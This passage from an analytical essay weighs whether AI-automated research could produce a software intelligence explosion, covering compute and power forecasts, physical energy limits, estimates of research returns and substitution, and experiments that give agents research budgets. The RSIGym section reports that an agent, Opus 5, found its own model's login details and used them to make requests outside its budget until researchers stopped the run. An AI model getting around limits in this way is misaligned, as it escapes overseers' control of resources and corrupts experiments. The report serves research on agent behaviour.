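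Investors already expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest data-centre companies at $777 billion in 2026 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Taiwan's *United Daily News* (2026) reports that Oracle expects its investment to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029. The companies are also running short of cash. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that their investment has grown about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown about 23%.

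Such forecasts have been too low before. In January 2026 the four companies that Fitzgerald follows planned to invest about $640 billion that year, and by July they planned to invest at least $720 billion. A flat line from 2028 onwards may only mean that analysts have little information beyond the companies' plans. Even flat spending would buy more computing power each year, because chips' performance per dollar is rising. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that it has risen about 49% a year since 2023. The next table applies that rate to the budgets in Vanguard's chart. It assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, that chips make up a constant share of spending after that, and that no chips wear out.

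| Year | Spending | AI compute at year's end (million H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 20 | 3-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 124 | 2.3-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 238 | 1.9-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 394 | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 648 | 1.6-fold |

There may not be enough electricity for all these chips. The IEA expects another 120 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, three-quarters of it (90 gigawatts) for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, which would bring AI's total to about 120 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which Heffernan also cites, finds that energy efficiency improves about 1.34-fold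 a year. At that rate, 120 gigawatts could run about 350 million H100-equivalents in 2030, little more than half the number in the table. This estimate is somewhat too low because it leaves out sites that opened during 2026, but it suggests that the power and spending forecasts can't both be right unless chip efficiency improves faster.

### The energy needed for very large runs

Some forecasts involve far more compute than anyone could buy by 2030. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be a huge project but a conceivable one. It would take 10¹⁸ joules, on the convenient assumption that a data centre does 10¹² FLOP per joule. Spread over 100 days, that is 116 gigawatts, almost four times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, the data centres would cost $4–5 trillion,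 or about four years of the spending that analysts expect.

A run of 10³⁵ FLOP isn't conceivable with such hardware. Completing it in a year would take about 3,200 terawatts (a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts). According to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*, the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3.3 terawatts, so the run would need roughly a thousand times as much. If the energy came from nuclear power, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about twice as strongly as human activity does now. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes heating from computation as a possible limit for this reason.

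Cotra's evolution anchor, an estimate of all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons, was 10⁴¹ FLOP. Doing that much computing in a year would take 3.2 billion terawatts of power, compared with the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach Earth.

The figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule is slightly high for today's data centres. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity by site. Dividing these by the power of the computing equipment gives 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule for New Carlisle and 2.3 × 10¹² for Colossus 2, but these figures assume peak speed and leave out cooling. With chips running at 30–40% of peak, and cooling and other overheads adding 20–40% to the power, the two sites do between 0.3 and 0.8 × 10¹² useful operations per joule. The same calculation gives 0.8 to 1.9 ×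 10¹² for three of the largest sites planned for the end of the decade. A figure of 10¹² is about right for data centres that will open around 2028, but today a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need closer to 200 gigawatts than 116.

### How much better chips could get

Today's chips store a bit as an electric charge, and they lose energy as heat whenever they charge or discharge a wire to change it. Smaller transistors and shorter wires reduce the loss, but engineers can't shrink them forever. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that such chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, that would take about 18 years.

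A different technology could in principle perform many more operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary circuits constantly erase bits, because most of their basic steps turn two bits into one. If an operation erases a thousand bits, which is a reasonable guess for a small multiplication, the limit is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. The table shows how much difference this makes.

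| Training run | At 10¹² FLOP per joule | With chips 200 times as efficient | At Landauer's limit, erasing 1,000 bits per operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁰ FLOP in 100 days | 116 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10³⁵ FLOP in a year | 3,200 terawatts | 16 terawatts | 9 gigawatts |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP in a year | 3.2 billion terawatts | 16 million terawatts | 9,000 terawatts |

With the best version of present technology, a single large data centre could do the first run, but the second would still need about five times the world's electricity, and the third about 90 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. So 10³⁵ isn't physically impossible, but anyone who forecasts it is assuming a new kind of computer. Nobody knows how to build a practical computer that comes close to Landauer's limit. Real circuits use far more energy than the minimum to keep random heat from flipping their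 bits, and they also use energy to move data.

Reversible computing is a way to get around Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit never discards information, so it can run its steps backwards and recover most of the energy it used. In many designs, the energy lost in each step is roughly proportional to how fast the circuit changes its charges. A chip running at a tenth of the speed might therefore lose a tenth as much energy per operation, but a company would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. At present prices this would raise the total cost, since chips cost much more than the electricity they use. Reversible computing would make more sense if chips were very cheap and power very scarce. Even then, the circuits would have to erase some bits to correct errors.

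### Data centres in orbit

Data centers in space would have plenty of sunlight and wouldn't face local opposition to power lines. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in 2025, would put AI chips on clusters of satellites that exchange data by laser. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is almost always in sunlight, and Google expects it to produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. Elon Musk's larger proposal is to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, which would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually at 100 kilowatts per tonne.

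Chips can be cooled in a vacuum, contrary to a common objection, but only by radiating heat away. A surface at 60 °C radiates about 600 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre in space needs a little under a square kilometre of two-sided radiator, or more if sunlight falls on it. Its solar panels need about three square kilometres. Radiators add weight and complexity, but they don't rule out data centres in space.

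Cost is a better objection. At 100 watts per kilogram, one gigawatt of satellites weighs 10,000 tonnes. Google thinks that launch prices could fall to about $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would make the launch cost $2 billion. If the satellites manage only 20 watts per kilogram and launch prices are $1,500 a kilogram, the launch costs $75 billion, more than the $44 billion it costs to build an entire data centre on the ground. Free sunlight also can't save much, because chips and buildings account for most of a data centre's expense. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about half a billion dollars a year.

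Putting data centers in orbit could save companies years of waiting for a grid connection, which is a good argument for it if power is the bottleneck. But satellites need as many chips as data centers on the ground. Musk's 100 gigawatts a year would require about 250 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the sites planned for 2028, more than seven times what the world is likely to add in 2026. Launching the satellites would take 18 flights a day if each rocket carried 150 tonnes.

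Radiation is another problem, though Google's tests are encouraging. When it exposed its chips to a proton beam, the memory began to show irregularities only at nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission. Broken chips are much harder to replace in orbit, so operators would have to launch spares or accept a gradual loss of capacity. Satellites also exchange data more slowly than neighbouring racks, which makes them better suited to AI systems doing research separately than to a single large training run. Orbital data centres might therefore add more to research labour than to experiments at the largest scale.

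Putting the chips in orbit wouldn't make the largest runs feasible either. With chips as efficient as today's, 10³⁵ FLOP in a year would need solar panels with about the area of the United States. At 100 watts per kilogram, the satellites would weigh 32 billion tonnes, and launching them at a million tonnes a year would take 32,000 years. Chips 200 times as efficient would cut that to 160 years.

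### Automated chip production

If AI systems and robots could build chip factories, power plants and more robots, the amount of hardware might grow without depending on human workers or investors. Suppose such an economy started with 30 gigawatts of power for AI and doubled it every year. It would take about 17 years to reach the 3,200 terawatts needed for a run of 10³⁵ FLOP, or about nine years to reach the 16 terawatts that the same run would need with the best chips of the present kind.

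The doubling time is the doubtful part of the estimate. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features, and it ships around fifty a year. Each machine depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers, so robots would have to take over the whole supply chain as well as the factory. Some of the steps also have to happen one after another, as Trammell argues about robot factories. A supporter of fast doubling can answer that the first copy of an industry is always the slowest to build, and that factories have grown very fast in wartime. But car factories could switch to making aircraft engines because they already had suitable machines and workers, which few existing factories have for making lithography machines.

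Robots that can run the whole chip industry would probably require AI well beyond today's. A forecaster can therefore assume automated factories when predicting what happens after AI has transformed research, but not when estimating the supply of chips for that transformation.

### How long a model can let compute grow

The spending and power forecasts imply that the world's AI compute will grow 7- to 12-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. If the recent trend of 2.5-fold a year continued instead, it would grow almost 40-fold. A leading developer might also triple its share of the total, though only once. It is therefore reasonable to model such a company as having 10 to 100 times as much compute by 2030. If λ is 0.6 and the company expands its AI researchers and its experiments together, research would be about 4 times as fast with 10 times the compute and 16 times as fast with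 100 times the compute, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The company's research labour could grow faster than its total compute. Running an AI agent depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and these have recently improved faster than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents, measured by an index that accounts for both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A model with a single number for compute would miss this difference, which matters most if experiments are the bottleneck, because the extra agents would then add little.

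A cautious model should have compute growing about 1.5-fold a year after 2030, the rate that flat spending and steadily cheaper chips would allow. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take almost six years. In models where r is below 1, software's long-run growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so a slowdown in compute growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would eventually cut software's growth rate by 63%. Models where r is above 1 depend much less on new chips, because software progress can keep accelerating on existing ones.

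Compute could grow faster than this if, for example, AI had already begun to transform the economy, but the present kind of technology would still limit the total. If AI used as much electricity as the whole world does now, it would have about 100 times the power it had at the end of 2025. If chips also became 200 times as efficient, compute would increase about 20,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Compute that tripled every year, as it did in 2025, would reach that limit around 2035.

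## Statistics from the history of research

The models of AI research need values for r and σ. Economists usually estimate such values by comparing how much research people did in the past with how much the technology improved. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for a range of industries, products and firms. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Where the data cover spending instead of staff, it divides spending by researchers' wages to estimate the number of researchers.

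Bloom and colleagues found that ideas were getting harder to find in every area they studied. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace for decades, but by the time of the study it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher had fallen by the same factor.

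Over about 44 years, chip density doubled 22 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 22 by 4.2 gives an r (λ/β) of about 5. Data on steady growth give only this ratio, so estimating β requires assuming a value for λ. The value of β was about 0.19 if researchers never duplicated one another's work (λ = 1), and about 0.11 if λ was 0.6.

The fall in productivity is therefore weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion than it seems. It shows that β is above 0, but an explosion requires only that β be below λ. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the one before, while in the simplest AI model each doubling of software efficiency supplies 100% more researchers. If AI software had the same r as chip density, its progress would accelerate very quickly, but its r may be different.

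Bloom and colleagues had to leave out many technologies because they couldn't tell which research had contributed to them. For example, better electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all lowered the price of light, and the team didn't know how to count everyone who had worked on them. It is similarly hard to tell which research has contributed to AI software.

### Estimating r for software

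The simplest estimate of r for software again divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends this method only for rough calculations. It works best when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. If a field has only recently started hiring faster, software progress may still be catching up, in which case the estimate of r will be too low.

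The choice of whom to count can affect r more than the choice of method. Tadepalli reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector have grown only about 23% a year. If software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.1 with OpenAI's staff as the research input and 4.4 with the whole sector's. Neither count is obviously right, because OpenAI uses ideas from people it doesn't employ, but much of the sector's work never reaches a leading model.

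Efficiency is also hard to measure because researchers have to infer it, for instance from how much less compute a newer program needs to reach an old program's score. Erdil and colleagues point out that the estimate depends on the test and on the size of the program, because some innovations save much more compute in large applications than in small ones. They also found that the available measures of research input often don't explain past progress any better than a model in which research effort has no effect. Since nobody believes that research has no effect, this suggests that we can learn little from the data.

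Computer chess has unusually good data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has received frequent updates since 2013, and anyone can measure how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, so Erdil and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for sudden jumps. They estimated an r of 0.83, slightly too low for an explosion. But the 2020 jump depended on methods that researchers had developed largely outside chess, and a count of effort on chess programs would miss that work.

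The table gives this and other published estimates. Some are from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), some from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and others from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| Software | r | Range | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Erdil and colleagues |
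| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Game-playing AI, by data needed | 1.6 | | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | | Erdil and colleagues |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | | Forethought |

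Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The three figures for image recognition probably rely on much the same record of progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. Forethought divided a 28% annual improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% annual growth in research. It inferred the 7% from the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, although most programmers don't invent algorithms.

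For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of papers published on language processing and deep learning. This count leaves out work that spread from other fields, such as the transformer's shortcuts between layers, which came largely from research on image recognition. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although the arrival of models that reason at length may have raised it.

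Forethought thinks figures like these understate r. They usually measure savings in training compute and leave out gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and the tools around a model. Counting these gains might double r, and counting new capabilities might double it again. These corrections are reasonable if the count of researchers already includes the people who made the extra gains, but the size of the corrections is a guess. With them, Forethought estimates that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. It then lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because some past progress may have depended on more computing power. Each new scale of training may have let researchers find easy improvements that nobody could try before, and those would run out sooner if the scale stopped rising.

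### How fast AI software has improved

The numerator of r is as uncertain as the denominator. The next table lists estimates of annual efficiency growth and the r each implies if research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate in Tadepalli's main calculation.

| What improved | Gain per year | Range | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | | 0.1 |
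| Image-recognition training | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 | 1.1 |
| Language-model training | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Value used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.6-fold | 2 to 37 | 1.5 |
| Training and running models, in Forethought's overall estimate | 4-fold | | 1.6 |

The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the savings to today's largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes that save more compute in larger models, so the gain that would appear at any scale was only 2.6-fold over the eleven years.

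The figure of 1.09 is probably too low as a forecast for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because innovations that help mainly at large scale still help a company that already trains at large scale. But the company may lack a steady supply of such innovations, since past researchers found theirs while the scale was rising. The 2.7-fold estimate, which comes from 231 language models, could be too high, because some of the gains it attributes to software may have required the growth in compute.

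The estimate for running models measures the efficiency that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. It is based on the falling price of openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. But it covers few models over a short period, from April 2024 to November 2025. Prices can also fall because a developer spends more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the compute needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute when made this way. A company with no new chips could do this only by taking compute from other uses.

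Some narrower fields have improved much faster. Forethought lists doublings every four to six months for training translation systems, every four months for the board game Go, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. These figures cover short periods and come from rougher analyses. A field can improve very fast soon after researchers take it up, and that early pace is a poor guide to what a hundred times more work would achieve.

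### Researchers and chips grew together

If an estimate counts only people, it attributes to them any progress that came from more computing power. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate for language models, using OpenAI's staff and compute instead of published papers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency improved roughly threefold.

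The combined estimate gives compute a weight of two thirds and staff a weight of one third, about their shares of research spending. In a competitive market, a company that spends well buys compute and staff until another dollar on either adds equally to research, so the shares should reflect how much each input contributes. With these weights, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is 0.96, compared with 1.3 when only staff are counted. Chips also got cheaper, so the amount of compute grew faster than spending on it. Allowing for that would lower r further.

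The larger reduction applies when the number of AI researchers grows but the number of experiments stays fixed. If thinking has a weight of one third, the Cobb-Douglas condition for an explosion is r above 3. Ho and Whitfill use an equivalent test, dividing r by three and comparing the result with 1. Their estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs falls to 0.32. All three are below 1, so on these figures AI labour alone would not cause an explosion.

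But if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, there is no reason to divide by three. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs would then be 0.96, which is too close to 1 to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

The weights are hard to check against past progress because staff, compute and efficiency have all grown at the same time. The next table assumes β is 0.5 and gives three explanations of the same growth at OpenAI, all of which fit the record equally well.

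| Explanation of past progress | Effect of doubling researchers alone | Effect of doubling experiment compute alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers did everything | 57% faster | none |
| Compute had a weight of two thirds | 12% faster | 25% faster |
| Compute did everything | none | 34% faster |

If the stock of chips is fixed, progress accelerates only under the first explanation. Under the others, it slows down even if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, though the middle explanation comes very close to allowing acceleration. Another few years of growth at the same rates wouldn't help researchers choose between them. They would need data from periods or companies in which one input grew much faster than usual while the other didn't.

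All the software estimates of r share this weakness. Growing compute may have helped researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms may have persuaded companies to buy more compute and hire more people. A close correlation between research input and progress would be consistent with causation in either direction.

### What companies' spending implies about substitution

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the ease of replacing compute with labour, without having to measure software progress. They infer it from how four AI companies divided their research budgets between the two as prices changed. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

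If a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can, and the constant-elasticity formula holds, then

research compute per employee = constant · (w/p)^σ

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company uses 3.2 times as much compute per employee, so it spends a smaller share of its budget on compute. If σ is 2, it uses a hundred times as much and spends a larger share on it. Researchers can therefore infer σ from how the company responds to prices, provided nothing else changed what it wanted to buy.

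Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during these years, and the companies' compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. Whitfill and Wu's main version therefore gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). By this estimate, compute and researchers are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop AI labour from speeding up research.

The other version of the estimate replaces compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest training run. The price of such an experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of the run. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. The companies kept paying for them anyway, as one would expect if researchers can't do without experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but with a standard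 error of 0.18 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't increase research output unless the number of experiments also rises.

The same purchases can support both conclusions, depending on what economists count as one unit of input. If a company's research compute and its flagship model both grew a thousandfold, the company bought a thousand times as much compute but could run no more large experiments than before.

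The main version has somewhat better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. This favours the version with large experiments, though not conclusively, because the added variable could make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

Whitfill and Wu tried several variations. The estimates of σ are all near or below zero in the version with large experiments, but they vary more in the main version.

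| Data or method | σ with total research compute | σ with large experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Changing how Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices lowers their main estimate to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. At 0.89, compute and labour would be weak complements, and research effort would have a ceiling. The estimate for 2020 onwards isn't clearly above 1 either, because its standard error is 0.67.

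The consistency of the other column is less reassuring than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments never changes in their data. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

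### Objections to the company data

Commenters on an early version of the study found other problems. One noticed that the public list of models, the source of the compute figures, implies that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for research in 2024. That would have cost roughly $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute that year. The reply was that an error of constant size doesn't affect σ, which depends on changes in compute, not its level. That is correct, but when an error is more than thirtyfold, it is hard to trust that it stayed constant over ten years. Whitfill agreed that the error should make people less certain of the estimates.

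Another commenter doubted that companies balance their spending as the method assumes. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50% and doubling its chips by only 18%, even though the company spends more on chips. Using his guess about spending, the gap between what Anthropic buys and what it should buy is about ninefold. The gap is still about 3.5-fold using Whitfill's figures for OpenAI in 2024, which were $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. The guesses may be wrong, but Whitfill accepted that prices may not reflect what the inputs really cost, because hiring quickly is difficult and large buyers get discounts on chips. If those hidden costs changed over time, the estimates of σ would be biased.

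The method also treats all researchers as equally skilled and fast. Even if a company can't replace experiments by hiring more people, smarter or faster researchers might get more from each experiment. Companies can't hire many people who think ten times as fast, so their past spending is almost no evidence of what would happen if they could. Whitfill agreed with this objection too.

Of the objections, the one about software efficiency has the clearest effect on the numbers. If better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the price of chips. The main version leaves this out and so overstates σ. If wages rose 1.5-fold a year relative to the price of compute while efficiency doubled every eight months, an estimate of 2.58 would fall to about 1.4. Labour and compute would still be substitutes, but weaker ones. In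 the version with large experiments, σ doesn't change, because better software doesn't affect how many of them a company can run.

### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

The estimates of r assume that AI systems can already do all the research. Tadepalli instead models a period in which they gradually take it over. AI research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work on them each unit of compute provides. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and a very high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other.

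If only efficiency rises, AI researchers become plentiful but have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't do. If only capability rises, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles for the same increase in effort, where the ceiling is the most that a fixed staff could achieve with unlimited AI labour.

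For efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of software progress, with half the weight on the cost of running models. The average is a 2.5-fold improvement a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency returns are therefore 1.07, which is barely enough for an explosion.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with the share that AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The calculation has several steps:

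1. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a sevenfold rise each year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of this growth in doublings, and more training compute for the rest. Software alone would raise the horizon about 2.4-fold a year.
3. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The human share would then shrink by a factor of about 3.2 a year.
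4. With a σ of 0.61 between tasks, this would raise the ceiling on research output about 20-fold a year. Comparing that growth with the 2.4-fold growth in staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

The third step is based on little data. METR has measured human completion times for 96 tasks in the sample, but only 15 of these take longer than four hours, and Tadepalli's main estimate depends on those 15. The longest takes 18.5 hours, while many research projects take months. If he had fitted the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would automate only about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring.

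The value of σ in the last step also comes from outside AI research. Tadepalli takes it from Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* and notes that no direct estimate exists. A lower σ would make the human tasks a tighter bottleneck and reduce capability returns.

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of six inputs from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the combinations.

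| Result | Share of combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The range for research input leaves out the 23% annual growth of staff across the sector, which would raise efficiency returns to more than 4. The ranges also give some weight to the 1.09-fold estimate of software progress, which would lower returns to 0.1. The inputs come from different periods, and all describe past AI development, whereas the question is about research that AI systems mostly do themselves.

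The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the combinations. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

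Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so none of these percentages account for a shortage of experiments. Ho and Whitfill's weights give a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Counting the past growth of compute as a research input would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.8 and capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.6. If the number of experiments then stayed fixed, the threshold for both would rise from 1 to 3, and neither would reach it. If better software reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduced the compute needed to run AI researchers, the threshold would return to 1. Capability returns would then be well above the threshold, and efficiency returns would be below it by much less than the estimate's margin of error.

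## Controlled experiments on compute and research results

Historical data can't separate the effect of researchers from the effect of chips, because companies added both at the same time. An experiment can change one and hold the other fixed. To test the effect of compute directly, experimenters would give many copies of the same AI agent the same problem and randomly assign each copy a compute budget for experiments. They would then retest each copy's best solution and measure how the improvement varies with the budget. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that they should choose the budgets and the rules for stopping and retrying in advance. Where possible, whoever judges the results should not know which budget produced them.

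A fuller test would also vary the number of agents. Doubling agents and compute together would show how much parallel work overlaps (λ), and the increase in resources needed for each further improvement would show how fast ideas get harder to find (β). Varying only the number of agents would show how well labour replaces experiments (σ), but the change would have to be large, because doubling labour has nearly the same effect whether σ is 0.71 or 1. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 3.9-fold if σ is 0.71 and 10-fold if it is 1. A company could make a change that large with AI agents but not with human staff.

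### Agents with different budgets

The closest published test is a small one, *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to improve a small open model and the program around it. The budget covered training, generating data and running the model, but not the agent's own thinking, so extra money mainly bought experiments. On each of two benchmarks, one of software bugs and one of command-line tasks, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each worked with $500 and then started over with $1,000.

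With the larger budget, Astra's system succeeded in 7 more of 300 attempts at the software bugs and 5 more of 267 at the command-line tasks. Opus 5's system also did better on the software bugs, but its score on the command-line tasks fell from 27% to 21%, even though Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440. With only one run per budget, these differences may be due to chance. No run used its whole budget, so the budget may not have been what limited the agents.

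Agents may also bypass a limit. In another run, Opus 5 found the login details for its own model and tested whether requests made with them would avoid the budget, which they did. The researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, but more unbudgeted use would ruin an experiment on compute.

Agents that choose to use more compute tend to score higher. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares 312 runs within fixed pairings of agent and model and finds a rank correlation of 0.55 between compute used and score. Among runs that used over three quarters of their budget, the correlation is 0.12, indistinguishable from zero, though the narrower range of compute use would weaken the correlation anyway. The agents decided how much compute to use, and an agent may continue because its search is already going well. Assigning budgets at random would remove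 this problem.

METR (2026) tested agents at higher spending levels, up to $10,000 in a single run. The agents competed in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. They started from a record of about 86 seconds. The budget covered both the agents' own inference and GPU time for experiments, with experiments taking 70–90% of it in most runs.

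GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting. Newer models' results kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending bought roughly the same extra speed-up, so the next small gain cost about five times as much at $5,000 as at $1,000. Opus 4.8 finished about 1.5% faster than the starting record and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%. Opus 4.8 and people would have achieved the same speed-up with a budget of about $3,300. This break-even budget depends heavily on the labour estimate, falling to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1% and rising to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. But RE-Bench and PaperBench, two earlier tests of AI research skills, showed a similar pattern, with agents ahead of people on small budgets and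 behind on large ones.

Much of the extra money went on similar attempts. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly new combinations of a few settings. The human contestants used far less compute. Two of them, who together set 25 of the 82 records, each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips, and one said that progress was limited by ideas. The labour needed for a 1% gain also stayed about the same while people cut the record from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of working hours come from two interviews and an AI judge.

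*TasteVal* holds the compute for experiments constant and varies the researcher, the reverse of the direct test. Every researcher gets 40 hours on one H100, and a separate agent writes the code. Models that thought for longer still found larger savings, so the gains from more labour had not reached their limit on this small problem.

### Automated research loops

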